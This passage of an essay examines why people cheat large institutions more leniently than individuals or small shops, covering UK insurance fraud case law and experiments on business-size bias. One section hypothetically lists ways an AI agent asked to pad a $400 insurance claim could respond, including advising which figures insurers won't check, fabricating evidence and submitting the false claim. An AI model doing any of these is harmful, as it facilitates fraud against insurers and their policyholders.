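# Cheating Large Institutions: Why People Judge It Leniently and How AI Agents Should Treat It

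## What counts as wrongdoing against a large institution

Cheating a large institution means taking money from a company, an insurer, an online platform or a government body by theft or deception. The sums are often small. A householder might round up an insurance claim, a shopper might lie to get a refund, or a business owner might deduct the cost of the family car. People tend to judge such acts more leniently than the same acts against a person or a small shop. AI agents are programs built on a language model that can carry out tasks for a user, such as filling in a claim form and sending it. Their makers now face the practical question of whether this leniency is right, because a user can ask an agent to tell the lie.

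### One overstatement, four victims

Suppose water ruins equipment that a self-employed person uses for work. The owner knows the loss is $4,000 but claims $4,400.

The party that pays may be a neighbour whose pipe burst, a family-run shop that fitted the pipe badly, a national insurer that covers the equipment, or the tax office, if the owner deducts the loss from business income. In all four versions the owner makes the same false statement, knows it is false and hopes to gain by it.

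Overstating a loss by $400 gains the owner less than $400 from the tax office, because a deduction reduces the tax bill only by lowering taxable income. ConsumerAffairs' *What is tax avoidance vs. tax evasion?* illustrates this with retirement saving. At a tax rate of 22 percent, an extra $400 of deductions saves $88. The owner would have to overstate the loss by about $1,800 to take $400 from the tax office, so anyone comparing the four victims has to decide whether to keep the size of the lie or the victim's loss the same.

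Unlike the neighbour, who can go and look at the damage, an insurer mostly depends on what the policyholder reports. For this reason, the Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales, which advise on law reform, described insurers in a 2010 paper as "particularly vulnerable to fraud".

The penalties for fraud also protect the insurer more than the neighbour. Under section 12 of the UK's *Insurance Act 2015*, an insurer owes nothing on a fraudulent claim by its own policyholder, so an owner who adds $400 to a genuine $4,000 claim can lose all of it. The insurer may also treat the policy as having ended when the fraud took place. Someone who exaggerates a loss in a lawsuit against the neighbour risks less. In Summers v Fairclough Homes (2012), an injury case summarised in the Law Commission's *Fraud by victims of personal injury*, the Supreme Court held that judges should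 strike out a whole claim at a late stage only in very exceptional circumstances. Otherwise the claimant keeps the honest part. Parliament tightened this rule for injury claims in 2015 but did not change it for property damage claims.

In a law journal article on Summers, Padfield and Nicholls asked why the two situations should differ when the neighbour has liability insurance, since an insurer then pays in both. The *Insurance Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* (2015) confirm that section 12 does not cover a false claim that an outsider makes against the insured person. People usually defend the harsher rule as a deterrent. As Lord Hobhouse pointed out in the House of Lords in 2001, a policyholder who could lose only the false part of a claim would have no reason not to try. English judges have also described insurance as a contract of good faith on both sides since at least 1866. Neither deterrence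 nor good faith implies that an insurer matters more than a neighbour.

### The main kinds of cheating

An institutional victim is a company, insurer, platform or government body that loses money to theft or deception. Researchers mostly study a few types of deception.

Claim padding means overstating the loss in an otherwise genuine insurance claim. One example is the $4,400 claim to the national insurer. Another is adding a watch that nobody stole to a list of burgled goods. Insurers call padding "soft" fraud and staged or invented losses "hard" fraud, and American insurance regulators do too, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Insurance Fraud*. Despite the milder label, soft fraud falls under the same New Jersey crime of insurance fraud as hard fraud, as Super Lawyers' *Soft vs. Hard Insurance Fraud in New Jersey* explains. *Soft Fraud* (2026), from New Zealand's Insurance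 Fraud Bureau, describes a variant in which a policyholder asks a builder to inflate a quote so that the insurer pays the excess, the share of the loss that the policyholder had agreed to bear.

Return fraud means getting a refund by lying about a product. For example, a shopper wears a jacket to a wedding, likes it, and gets a refund by telling the shop it was a disappointment. *2025 Retail Returns Landscape* (2025), a study by the National Retail Federation, the American retail trade body, counts returning an empty box or a counterfeit as fraud, but classifies "wardrobing", using something briefly and returning it for a full refund, separately as returns abuse. For a moral comparison, the lie is the better dividing line, because a shopper who admits to having worn the jacket has deceived nobody and the shop can refuse the return.

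A chargeback is the reversal of a card payment by the customer's bank. In a false chargeback, the customer lies to get the payment reversed. For example, someone orders a laptop through an online marketplace, receives it, and tells the bank that it never came. Visa's *Friendly fraud* describes how the bank then claims the money back on the customer's behalf, and the customer keeps both the laptop and the refund unless the seller can prove that the sale was valid. The seller may be a small trader, even if the customer is thinking of a large platform. Visa's term "friendly fraud" also covers cases that are not cheating, such as when a customer honestly does not recognise the seller's name on a bank statement.

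The Tax Policy Center's *Tax Cheats, Dodgers, Avoiders, And Evaders* gives the legal definition of tax evasion as "a voluntary, intentional violation of a known legal duty". Its example is a business owner who deducts the family car knowing that it is never used for business. EBSCO's *Tax evasion* lists overstated deductions, so the fourth version of the $400 case counts as evasion.

### Where lawful advantage ends

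Many actions cost an institution money without cheating it. A policyholder may claim every item that the policy covers. A shopper may order three sizes and return two if the shop's terms allow it. Retailers dislike this practice, called bracketing, but the National Retail Federation doesn't count it as fraud or abuse. A taxpayer may put money into a retirement account to lower their tax bill.

Honest mistakes are also lawful. British courts still use the definition of fraud from Derry v Peek (1889), which requires a false statement that the speaker knows is false, does not believe, or makes without caring whether it is true. Carelessness alone does not meet this definition, but deliberately avoiding the facts does. The UK government's Insurance Fraud Taskforce likewise said that people who make genuine mistakes are not fraudsters.

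Hard bargaining is difficult to distinguish from fraud, because a high opening figure and a padded one can be the same number. The Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission collected the English decisions. In Ewer (1937), a policyholder claimed the price of new goods for second-hand ones. The judge thought the claim "preposterously extravagant" but found no fraud, since the policyholder had been open about the basis of the figure and expected the insurer's assessors to reduce it. In Orakpo (1994), a landlord with 13 bedsits claimed lost rent on all of them when only three had tenants, and the court found fraud. Unlike the insurer in Ewer, the insurer in Orakpo could not see from the claim itself what was wrong with the figure.

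For the ruined equipment, then, "$4,400, the price of new replacements" may be an acceptable opening bid, but "$4,400, which is what I paid" is a lie if the receipts come to $4,000. Courts treat inventing an item as worse. In Lek v Mathews (1927), a collector claimed £44,000 for stolen stamps, and the insurers produced evidence that some of the stamps on the list had never existed. The House of Lords held that claiming for things one never had is fraud, even if the claimant sincerely believes the total is about right.

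Courts disregard trivial falsehoods, but the extra $400 in the running case is 10 percent of $4,000 and may not count as trivial. One judge said in 2006 that £2,000 in a claim of over £700,000 would have been too small to taint the whole claim, even if the claimants had included it deliberately. But in Galloway, the nearest precedent to the running case, a burglary victim who had really lost about £16,000 added £2,000 for a computer that did not exist, and the Court of Appeal refused the entire claim. Lord Justice Millett objected to measuring the lie against the genuine loss at all, because the people with the largest losses would then be free to tell the largest lies. The two commissions thought proportion could sometimes matter, but they rejected any permitted margin of fraud, even 1 percent.

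A lie also isn't cheating in the sense that matters here if it gets the liar nothing beyond what they were owed. In *Versloot Dredging BV and anr v HDI Gerling Industrie Versicherung AG* (2016), the owners of a flooded ship had told their insurers a false story about an alarm to speed up a claim for some €3.2 million. The story turned out to make no difference to what the insurers owed, and four of the five UK Supreme Court judges held that the owners could still recover despite their dishonesty. A forged receipt for equipment that really cost $4,000 likewise isn't cheating in this sense unless it overstates the price, for example as $4,400.

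### What studies measure

Researchers can study how people regard the $400 lie by asking how wrong it is, whether they would tell it themselves, or what punishment the liar deserves. They can also give people a real opportunity to lie and observe whether they do. The results may not agree, and writers often treat one of these measures as if it were another.

People can easily judge an act wrong and still intend to do it. Seglin (2008), an ethics columnist, ran an informal poll about an online game accused of copying Scrabble, and many readers replied that playing it was not OK but that they would keep playing. Seglin suspected that they did not really think it wrong, since a sincere belief would have made them stop. That inference seems too quick, because people often knowingly do things they think are wrong. A survey that records only their judgements will not detect this.

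Measuring behaviour requires a different kind of study. Tobol, Siniver and Yaniv (2025) used a supermarket delivery that contained a product the customer had not ordered, and recorded whether the customer reported it. This shows what people do with a real windfall, but keeping quiet about a supermarket's mistake is quite different from writing a false number on a form. Martuza, Sjåstad and Thorbjørnsen (2023) open *The Big Dishonesty* by asking both whether consumers find it more acceptable to cheat a big business and whether they are in fact more dishonest toward one.

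The National Retail Federation's study mixes different measures. Its table of what shoppers "admit doing" includes a figure for bending the truth that appears to come from a question about whether bending the truth is ever acceptable. Elsewhere the same answer is reported as approval of bending "the rules", which a person could do without lying.

Wanting an act punished is also different from judging it wrong. The Utah Insurance Department's *What Is Insurance Fraud?* reports tolerance of fraud, the wish for light penalties and unwillingness to report an acquaintance as three separate findings. Someone could think padding a claim is plainly wrong and still want no penalty for it because they dislike insurers.

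### Less grave, not wrong, victimless

People may judge the $400 lie less serious when a national insurer pays than when a family-run shop does, because losing $400 can spoil the shop's week but makes no visible difference to the insurer's accounts. They still accept that both lies are wrong. Anyone who says that padding the insurer's bill is not wrong at all is making a much stronger claim and needs to explain why the lie is permissible, for instance because the insurer cheated first.

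An intermediate position is that stealing from a large institution can be wrong but excusable. The Conversation's *Is it wrong to steal from large corporations?* asks whether anything could make such theft "right, or excusable". A justification makes the act right, while an excuse only reduces the blame for a wrong act, as hunger may for someone who steals food.

"Victimless" is the factual claim that nobody loses. It is false, because someone always bears at least part of the $400. If the insurer will never notice, that is at most a reason to rank the lie as less serious. Even if nobody lost anything, the lie might still be wrong, if lying for gain is wrong in itself.

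The seriousness of a wrong can also depend on its effect on the wrongdoer, not just on the victim's loss. A reader of a philosophy website asked whether consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, should think it less immoral to steal from Walmart than from a corner shop. Leaman (2013) answered "Not really". Leaman accepted that Walmart would barely feel a minor theft, but counted the effect on the thief, who may become more willing to steal, and from more victims. Leaman acknowledged that this argument can also support judging theft from the small shopkeeper more harshly, because it does more harm and may therefore damage the thief's character more.

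Treating padding as ordinary wrongdoing means treating it like the same lie, for the same sum, against a private person. An agent can respond the same way to requests for help with either lie and still think that the private person is hurt more.

### What an AI agent can do when asked

Suppose the owner of the ruined equipment gives an AI agent the receipts, which add up to $4,000, and asks for a claim of $4,400. The agent has several courses open to it, some of which it can combine:

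- advise, for example by explaining which figures an insurer is unlikely to check;
- draft the letter with the false figure, or make evidence to support it;
- submit the false claim through the insurer's website;
- help with the true part only, by preparing a well-documented claim for $4,000;
- warn the owner of the consequences;
- decline.

Drafting already includes fake images and altered documents as well as letters. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a law firm's briefing, shows photographs of minor car and water damage beside versions that an image model altered to make the damage look far worse. The British insurer Aviva detected more than 18,400 suspect claims of all kinds in 2025, and eWeek's *UK Insurers Face AI-Doctored Claims as Aviva Fraud Hits £233M* (2026) reports that fraudsters now use AI to fake accident scenes and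 alter documents.

A warning can be useful in itself, because the owner may not realise that the extra $400 puts the other $4,000 at risk. Debevoise notes that most property policies in the United States allow the insurer to refuse the whole claim after a deliberate lie, although insurers often pay the undisputed part when their proof is weak. The Insurance Fraud Bureau points out that a partner on a joint policy can also lose cover, even if they did not know about the lie.

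Advising and drafting are both forms of complicit facilitation, in which a language model gives guidance or support that helps a user carry out an unlawful act. Submitting goes further because it removes the last human decision. After receiving advice or a draft, the owner still has to decide whether to send the false figure, and may change their mind. When the agent submits the form, the insurer's staff also rely on a statement that comes from the agent. Advice about how insurers value old equipment can help honest claimants too, but a false figure on a submitted form has no honest use.

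The owner remains responsible when an agent does the filing. The New Jersey offence covers anyone who knowingly "makes, or causes to be made" a false statement, and telling an agent to file one fits the second phrase. The information available to the agent also matters. If the owner had lied to the agent and withheld the receipts, the agent would have passed on the falsehood innocently, as an honest secretary might.

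An innocent claimant can become a wrongdoer partway through a claim. The *Insurance Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* give the example of a policyholder who files a genuine claim in January and adds an invented loss in March; the fraudulent act then dates from March. An agent with continuing access to the claim could make that March amendment in seconds. It might also claim $4,400 in good faith and find receipts a week later that show a smaller loss. Lord Justice Mance held in 2002 that an honest claim may become fraudulent if the policyholder learns that it is exaggerated and still maintains it. The agent would be maintaining the claim each time it repeated the figure in a later message.

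## How much more leniently people treat cheating of large organisations

In the early 1950s, the American sociologist Erwin Smigel interviewed a random sample of 212 settled residents of Bloomington, Indiana, about stealing from a small business, a large business and the US government. He published the results in 1956. When the residents had to say which of the three they would steal from, they chose large business most often, government next and small business least.

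The government was by far the largest of the three, so people were not simply ranking victims by size. Patriotism, fear of punishment and the thought that cheating the government means cheating oneself also influenced their answers. The question also forced a choice, so even someone who thought all three thefts were seriously wrong had to name one. The ranking therefore shows which theft people minded least, but not how many of them found any theft acceptable.

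*Crimes against bureaucracy* (Smigel and Ross, 1970) reprinted the study alongside other work on theft from organisations, including Horning's research on factory workers. In 1959 and 1960 Horning interviewed 88 men at an American television plant about taking things from work. Most of them distinguished between company property, personal property and property of uncertain ownership, which included screws, nails, scrap and other small, cheap, plentiful items. The workers thought that taking company property had a victim, the corporation, but that taking things of uncertain ownership had none. About nine in ten said they had taken something from the plant, intentionally or not. Horning did not choose the men at random, so the figure may not hold for the rest of the plant.

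### Judging big and small firms side by side

Experiments can measure leniency more precisely by keeping the act the same and changing only the victim. *Essays in Moral Decisions* (Martuza, 2024), a doctoral thesis at the Norwegian School of Economics, describes eight such experiments with 5,670 participants, which Martuza ran with Hallgeir Sjåstad and Helge Thorbjørnsen. Martuza told Karlsen (2024, *The psychology of cheating*) that the team wanted to know which types of firm people are more likely to cheat. All the participants lived in the United States and were recruited through Prolific, which pays people small sums to take part in research.

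Before the experiments, the team ran two short surveys. In one, 297 people rated from 0 to 10 how important it is to be truthful to big and small banks, technology companies, insurers and online retailers. Their ratings averaged about three quarters of a point lower for the big firms than for the small ones.

The gap was widest for online retailers, at 0.54 standard deviations (a measure of how much answers typically vary). For insurers it was only 0.17, which was no longer statistically significant once the team corrected for making several comparisons. If these ratings are a guide, people would judge cheating the insurer in the $400 case only a little more leniently because it is national instead of local.

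In the other survey, the team told a nationally representative sample of 498 Americans to assume that nobody could detect a lie, then asked whether it was more acceptable to deceive a big firm or a small one. The firms were banks for some participants and technology companies for others. About 26 percent chose the big firm, 1 percent chose the small one, and 73 percent said both were equally unacceptable. Participants couldn't answer that both lies were fine, so the survey didn't measure how many people think that.

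Nearly three quarters of people saw no moral difference when they compared the two firms, but in the experiments each participant dealt with only one.

The table gives the results of all eight. The figures for the shoe returns are average answers on a scale from −100 ("no way") to 100 ("for sure"). The other figures are percentages of participants.

| Experiment | Participants | What participants could do | Big firm | Small firm | Reliable difference? |
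|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 393 | Return worn shoes with a false complaint | −7.4 | −18.2 | No |
| 1b | 972 | Same | 21.0 | −0.9 | Yes |
| 1c | 983 | Same | 12.8 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 2a, round one | 385 | Report a correct guess of a die roll | 60.5% | 46.8% | Yes |
| 2a, round two | 385 | Same | 53.3% | 43.2% | Yes |
| 2b | 588 | Same | 52.7% | 52.4% | No |
| 2c | 591 | Same | 57.1% | 41.0% | Yes |
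| 3a | 585 | Keep quiet about an undercharge | 78.6% | 55.7% | Yes |
| 3b | 1,178, in four groups | Same | 69.0% | 48.1% | Yes |

### Returning worn shoes

The first three experiments were about return fraud. Participants imagined arriving at an out-of-town wedding without dress shoes, buying a pair at a shop called Nimbus and wearing them. The shoes fitted well enough, but the participants had others at home, and Nimbus accepted returns from dissatisfied customers for 30 days. Some participants read that Nimbus was a multinational with more than 1,000 stores, and others that it was a local, family-run shop. The team then asked, "How likely would you be to return the shoes by expressing dissatisfaction?"

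Experiment 1a tested 393 people, who on average treated cheating the big company slightly more leniently. The gap was 0.16 standard deviations, which chance could easily produce, with a margin of error from just below zero to 0.36. Martuza and colleagues repeated the test with more than twice as many people and found a clear gap of 0.34. A further repeat found a smaller gap of 0.18. Experiment 1a's margin of error includes both of these gaps as well as zero, so its sample was probably too small to show whether there was a real difference.

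Being small gave Nimbus, a family shop, only limited protection. Its average score was close to zero, with answers spread widely on both sides, which means that many participants were prepared to deceive it.

The wording leaves some doubt about how many participants saw the return as a lie, since someone might honestly feel dissatisfied with shoes they no longer need, even if they have nothing to complain about. This would affect the big and small versions equally, so it matters more for the overall level of dishonesty than for the gap between them.

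### Lying about a die roll

Participants had nothing at stake when they said what they would do with imaginary shoes. The next three experiments gave people a real chance to lie for money.

Participants first rated text supposedly from the website of a shop or hotel, then played a bonus game supposedly funded by the same business. Each person silently picked a number from 1 to 6, saw the result of a die roll and reported whether the guess had been right. A correct guess was worth the number rolled, so a 4 was worth £4. The business did not exist, but the team did pay ten participants, chosen by lottery.

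Because the guess stayed in the participant's head, nobody could catch a liar. The team could still estimate how many people lied, since a guess matches a fair die one time in six. If *r* is the share of people who report a correct guess, then:

- liars as a share of everyone = *r* − 1/6
- liars as a share of those who guessed wrong = (*r* − 1/6) ÷ (5/6)

Dividing by 5/6 leaves out the people who guessed right. They had no reason to lie, so their answers reveal nothing about their honesty.

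In Experiment 2a, the sponsor was either EveryDayMart, a chain with over 5,000 stores, or a corner shop called Mike's Store. If 600 people played for each sponsor's money, about 100 in each group should guess right. At the rates in the experiment, 363 people (60.5 percent) would report a correct guess when playing for EveryDayMart's money, so about 263 would be lying. That is 44 percent of all players and 53 percent of those who guessed wrong. With Mike's Store, 281 would report a correct guess and about 181 would be lying, which is 30 percent of all players and 36 percent of those who guessed wrong.

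| Sponsor | Reported a correct guess | Liars among all players | Liars among wrong guessers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EveryDayMart | 60.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Mike's Store | 46.8% | 30% | 36% |

Martuza reports liars only as a share of all players. Their share of wrong guessers better measures how many people lie when they have something to gain, and by that measure the gap grows from about 14 points to 16. Both calculations assume that everyone who guesses right says so and that one in six players guesses right. In a group of about 190 people, roughly the number who played for each sponsor, the true share of correct guesses would typically differ from one in six by up to three percentage points.

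Participants then played another round. The gap was narrower this time, and subtracting one sixth gives 36.6 percent liars against the big shop and 26.5 percent against the small one. (The thesis prints the first of these as 31.6 percent, which is a slip in the subtraction.)

The team worried that the name "Mike's Store" had influenced people because it suggests a person as well as a small shop. Experiment 2b therefore used similar names for its two businesses: Indigo Hotels and Resorts, with more than 8,000 hotels, and Indigo Hotel, with 42 rooms. The gap disappeared, and unlike Experiment 1a, this experiment was large enough to rule out a difference of ten points or more in either direction.

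The team suspected that some participants had not noticed how small the little hotel was, and a follow-up analysis of how large people thought it was gave this some support. Experiment 2c kept the descriptions but renamed the hotels "Grand Hotels and Resorts" and "Little Hotel Parkside", and a 16-point gap appeared between them.

People may have to notice a firm's size before it affects them. But the name "Little Hotel Parkside" may also be endearing in a way that having 42 rooms is not. Most of the change between the two experiments was in the small hotel's share of reported correct guesses, which fell by 11 points, while the big chain's rose by 4. The comparison is rough because different people took part, and those in Experiment 2c were about 11 years older on average.

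Averaged over all rounds, an estimated 39 percent of participants lied when a big business was paying and 29 percent when a small one was. Little money was at stake. In Experiment 2a, ten of about 400 people won the lottery, so a lie raised a player's expected earnings by roughly 9 pence. The game is therefore a poor model of a decision about $400, although Dai, Galeotti and Villeval found in 2018 that people who cheat in laboratory tasks are more likely to commit fraud on public transport.

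### Keeping quiet about an undercharge

The last two experiments used imagined situations again. Participants pictured themselves shopping in a town they would probably never visit again. A self-service checkout charged them $1.89 for an item that normally cost $18.90, and they could tell an employee or leave.

In Experiment 3a, most people would have left either shop without saying anything, but the majority was 23 points larger at Colossal Mart, a chain with more than 1,000 stores, than at Lil Mart, a small independent shop. This was the largest difference in the series. People could keep the money in this scenario without lying, which may be why so many were willing to do it.

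Comparing a big firm with a small one can't show whether people cheat big firms more than they would an ordinary business or cheat small ones less. Experiment 3b therefore added a medium-sized shop called Mid Mart and a shop called Z Mart, whose size the description did not mention.

| Shop | Would leave without reporting the undercharge |
|---|---|
| Colossal Mart (big) | 69.0% |
| Z Mart (size not stated) | 64.9% |
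| Mid Mart (medium) | 63.6% |
| Lil Mart (small) | 48.1% |

People treated the small shop significantly better than each of the others, and Martuza found no significant difference between the big shop and either the medium one or the one of unstated size. If Z Mart shows how people treat a business whose size they don't know, about four fifths of the 21-point gap comes from people sparing the small shop, and only about a fifth from people taking more freely from the big one.

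Being small therefore reduces cheating against a firm more than being large increases it. Most people who keep the money at Colossal Mart would also keep it at an ordinary shop. On this evidence, a medium-sized regional insurer could expect about the same honesty from its customers as a national one.

The result is less certain than it looks. With roughly 295 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of several points between the medium and big retailers. Participants who read about a "retailer" with a self-service checkout may also have pictured a chain, which would mean Z Mart was not a neutral baseline. But Mid Mart, whose size participants knew, had about the same result as Z Mart.

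In the supermarket delivery experiment by Tobol and colleagues, customers who had placed more expensive orders were less likely to report the extra product. Those who did report it took 10.5 hours on average, and more loyal customers were quicker. This suggests that a customer's relationship with a particular shop can also matter. A story set in an unfamiliar town is designed to exclude that relationship.

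### How large the difference is

Martuza and colleagues combined the results of all eight experiments, including the null results, and estimated that people are 0.31 standard deviations more dishonest toward big businesses than small ones (95 percent confidence interval 0.19 to 0.42). If willingness to cheat follows a bell curve, a person dealing with a big firm will be more willing to cheat than a person dealing with a small one about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no bias.

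The average effect is therefore modest, but it could hide a strong effect in a minority of people. About a quarter of people in the survey on banks and technology companies said that deceiving the big firm was more acceptable. The gaps in the die and checkout experiments ranged from almost nothing to 23 points. The experiments could have produced similar results if a quarter of the population cheated only big firms and everyone else treated all firms alike. Testing this would require observing the same person dealing with both kinds of firm.

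It is also hard to tell how much of the effect is due to size. The small version of Nimbus was family-run, a local family ran Mike's Store, and Lil Mart was independent. People may have been sparing families and independent owners, whatever the size of their business. Indigo Hotel came closest to being distinguished only by its small size, and that experiment found no gap. The $400 case has the same ambiguity, since the shop that fitted the pipe badly is both small and family-run.

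The combined estimate also looks slightly more precise than it is, because it counts the two rounds of Experiment 2a as separate results although the same people played both. The thesis describes its conclusions as preliminary. According to Martuza's CV (2026), a journal has invited the team to revise a 2025 version of the paper, titled *Business-size bias in consumer dishonesty*.

None of the experiments involved an insurance claim, and the thesis suggests studying insurance fraud in future work. The team attributes the bias to people seeing big firms as less vulnerable and less moral. That explanation may apply differently to an insurer than to a shoe shop.

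Only some facts about a victim affect how much people cheat. In another experiment in the thesis, 1,176 Democratic and Republican voters could double their earnings by cheating someone. They were equally likely to do so whether the victim supported their own party or the other one. But in a study of 3,166 people from nine countries, participants cheated women less than people whose sex they did not know. Business size also seems to affect cheating, at least when people notice it.

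### Private persons, groups and institutions

All the victims in the business-size experiments were firms. The neighbour with the burst pipe is a private individual, and there is less evidence on whether people spare private individuals, and it is more mixed.

Settle, Passyn and colleagues, in *Tolerance Of Intellectual Property Theft*, asked members of the public how strongly they condemned several kinds of theft. People judged stealing someone's personal belongings significantly more reprehensible than stealing physical goods from a company. The researchers wanted to know whether people are more tolerant of theft that doesn't directly deprive the owner of anything, such as copying a film. That can't fully explain the leniency towards stealing from companies, because a company also loses the goods that are stolen from it.

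These judgements were about other people's thefts, but Soraperra, Weisel and Ploner (2019) compared how much people themselves cheat another person and an institution. Prosocial participants, who generally care about what others receive, cheated the person less, but more self-interested participants showed no such difference. The study did not find that people cheat a person more than an organisation, although Martuza cites it as evidence for this.

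The result makes sense if people seem lenient about cheating institutions because they are more reluctant to cheat other people. Someone who cares little about others' losses lacks that reluctance, so they would treat both victims alike. The owner of the ruined equipment might be more honest with the neighbour than with the insurer, or equally dishonest with both, depending on how much the owner cares about other people.

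An institution also differs from a person in that it represents many people. *Careful Cheating* (Amir, Kogut and Bereby-Meyer, 2016) tested the effect of this difference by comparing cheating an individual with cheating a group. People cheated the group more when the researchers described the harm only as a total. This difference disappeared when the researchers stated how much each member would lose. People then cheated more when the loss per person was small, whether the victim was an individual or a group.

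How someone describes a loss can change how people behave, even if the loss stays the same. "The insurer pays $400" and "each policyholder pays a fraction of a cent" may describe the same claim. Most people who pad a claim probably think of the insurer as paying, and nobody shows them a figure per policyholder. Seeing that figure might make them more willing to pad claims, because it would be so small.

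The experiments by Martuza's team and by Amir and colleagues involved small sums. Alós-Ferrer, García-Segarra and Ritschel (2022) raised the stakes in their Big Robber game, which had 640 participants. A "robber" could gain a large sum by taking some of the earnings of a big group of other participants. More than half of the robbers took as much as the rules allowed, and almost all took something. Yet the same people were quite generous in standard two-player games, such as sharing a sum of money with a stranger.

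This result is striking, but it is limited evidence about cheating, because the robbers deceived no one and the rules permitted them to take the money. They also stood to gain far more than in the two-player games, which may explain some of the difference. The victims were a group of individuals, with no company or office in between. The game does show that people who are generous to individuals may not hold back when taking from a crowd, so a policyholder who would never overcharge a neighbour may still pad an insurance claim.

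### What surveys add

Surveys can ask directly about insurance fraud or false refunds, which experiments usually only imitate. But they often ask about only one kind of victim, so their answers can't be compared across victims. The organisations that pay for these surveys also tend to be the ones that lose money to fraud.

The insurer Progressive, for example, surveyed 31,000 Americans by telephone (BenefitsPRO, *Survey checks consumer honesty*, 2001). Nine percent said they would commit insurance fraud if they knew they would not get caught, and 29 percent said they would never report someone they knew for it. Progressive has an interest in drawing attention to fraud, and attitudes may have changed in the 25 years since.

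Nine percent is far below the 30 to 44 percent who lied in the first round of Experiment 2a. One likely reason is that "insurance fraud" names a crime, whereas misreporting a guess feels like part of a game. People who overstate a loss by 10 percent may not consider it fraud, so they could sincerely answer no to Progressive's question. People may also be reluctant to admit fraud to a stranger on the telephone.

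Asking people what others would do avoids the embarrassment, but people tend to overestimate how dishonest others are. In studies with 8,127 participants, Martuza and colleagues gave people a chance to cheat and asked how many others would do so. On average, the estimates were 14 percentage points too high. A survey that finds widespread belief in claim padding may therefore overstate how common padding is.

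The National Retail Federation's 2025 study is a more recent source on refunds, but it also comes from the industry that loses the money. Like Progressive's survey, it can't show whether people are more lenient toward a large victim, because the same people weren't asked about lying to a neighbour who had sold them the jacket.

Researchers have studied the cheating of governments less than the cheating of shops. Smigel studied public attitudes to "chiseling", or cheating, on unemployment benefits, and also found that respondents felt freer to steal from a large business than from the government, but that work is some 70 years old. None of the eight business-size experiments had a public body as the victim, so it would be risky to assume that their results apply to a tax office. If people still feel as Smigel's respondents did, the owner of the ruined equipment would hesitate more over a false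 tax deduction than over a padded claim.

Online platforms are also largely missing from this research. The closest evidence is the survey of 297 people, in which the gap was widest for large online retailers and next widest for technology companies. But a marketplace differs from a retailer because the victim of a false chargeback may be a small trader. If people mainly make an exception for small businesses, that trader benefits only when the customer knows they are buying from one.

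## Why large organisations draw less moral concern

Someone who would pad a bill to a national insurer but not to a family-run shop may think that the insurer can afford it, that a company has no feelings to hurt, or that big companies deserve it. They may also picture nobody in particular losing the money, or want an excuse for taking it. Researchers have offered evidence for all five explanations, though some of the studies were not about cheating. The explanations overlap, but they suggest different ways to make the owner of the ruined equipment more honest.

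### A victim that seems hard to hurt

Martuza told Karlsen that "it probably feels worse to kick the little guy", and that people may find it hard to see big firms as victims because they don't expect the firms to be harmed. In the fourth grade, Martuza and a friend resold Pokémon cards at a profit and agreed to trade only with older children.

Martuza's thesis bases this idea on moral typecasting, a theory that the psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner published in 2009. According to the theory, people sort the parties to a harmful act into doers and sufferers, and struggle to see anyone as both. They blame or credit doers because doers seem able to plan and act, and they sympathise with and help sufferers because sufferers seem sensitive to pain. A chain with 1,000 shops looks like a doer, so people struggle to see it as a victim even when a customer cheats it. Because doers can be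 admirable, the theory predicts that people will feel little concern even for a big company with a spotless record.

Participants in the business-size experiments saw big firms as much less vulnerable than small ones. In Experiment 3a, they rated Lil Mart's vulnerability at 61 on average and Colossal Mart's at 20, on a scale from 0 to 100. The team then used mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of an effect runs through an intermediate step, to test whether these perceptions could explain the cheating.

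In the shoe-return scenario of Experiment 1c, for example, participants rated Nimbus 29 points less vulnerable as a multinational than as a family-run company, on a scale from −100 to 100. Among people who had read the same description, each point of lower perceived vulnerability went with about 0.31 points more willingness to lie about the shoes. Multiplying 29 by 0.31 gives 9 points, roughly three quarters of the 12-point gap in willingness between the two descriptions. In Experiment 1b, the same method attributes only 4.6 points of a 22-point gap, about a fifth, to perceived vulnerability.

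The team also tested whether other perceptions could explain the gap:

| Experiment | Perceived vulnerability | Perceived morality | Likeability and humanness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1b (shoes) | Explained part of the gap | Not tested | Likeability had no reliable role; humanness not tested |
| 1c (shoes) | Explained part of the gap | No reliable role | No reliable role |
| 3a (undercharge) | Mattered only through perceived morality | Explained part of the gap | Not tested |
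| 3b (undercharge) | Explained part of the gap | Explained part of the gap | No reliable role |

Experiment 3a counts against the view that people cheat big firms simply because the loss won't hurt them. Once the researchers controlled for how moral people thought the shop was, perceived vulnerability no longer predicted dishonesty directly. Instead, people saw the big shop as less vulnerable, those who saw a shop as less vulnerable also tended to think it less moral, and those who thought it less moral were more willing to keep its money. If people cheated Colossal Mart simply because it could absorb the loss, perceived vulnerability should have predicted dishonesty whatever they thought of the shop's morals.

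Yet in Experiment 3b, with the same undercharge, perceived vulnerability and perceived morality each explained part of the gap when analysed together. In Experiment 1c, morality explained none of it. The three experiments that measured both perceptions therefore produced three different patterns. The most consistent result is that people don't cheat big firms merely because they like them less.

If large organisations draw less moral concern because they seem less vulnerable, policyholders should become more honest after hearing bad financial news about their insurer, even if they don't like the company more or think it more ethical.

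### What mediation analysis cannot prove

The team randomly assigned people to read about a big or a small firm, so the difference in size must have caused the difference in average ratings. But the team didn't assign the ratings themselves at random, so the link between seeing a shop as invulnerable and cheating it is only a correlation, and there are other ways to explain it.

Participants rated the shop after saying what they would do. Someone who had just decided to keep Colossal Mart's money had a motive to describe it as rich and powerful. The decision to cheat would then be influencing how they saw the shop, while the analysis assumes the opposite.

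A separate attitude, such as resentment of corporations, could also lead a person both to rate the chain as immoral and to keep its money, without either causing the other. The data cannot show whether low vulnerability makes a firm seem less moral or a poor opinion of its morals makes people overlook its vulnerability. The team chose the first order because it fitted their theory.

The label "vulnerability" is also rather imprecise. In Experiments 1c, 3a and 3b, only one of the three ratings behind it was about vulnerability itself, while the others were about power and either wealth or profit. People can resent a firm's wealth without considering whether a loss would hurt it.

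Martuza accepts that the analysis doesn't rule out other models. A better test would change vulnerability directly, for example by telling half the participants that Colossal Mart is close to bankruptcy and seeing whether fewer of them keep the money than in the other half.

### A victim that seems unable to feel

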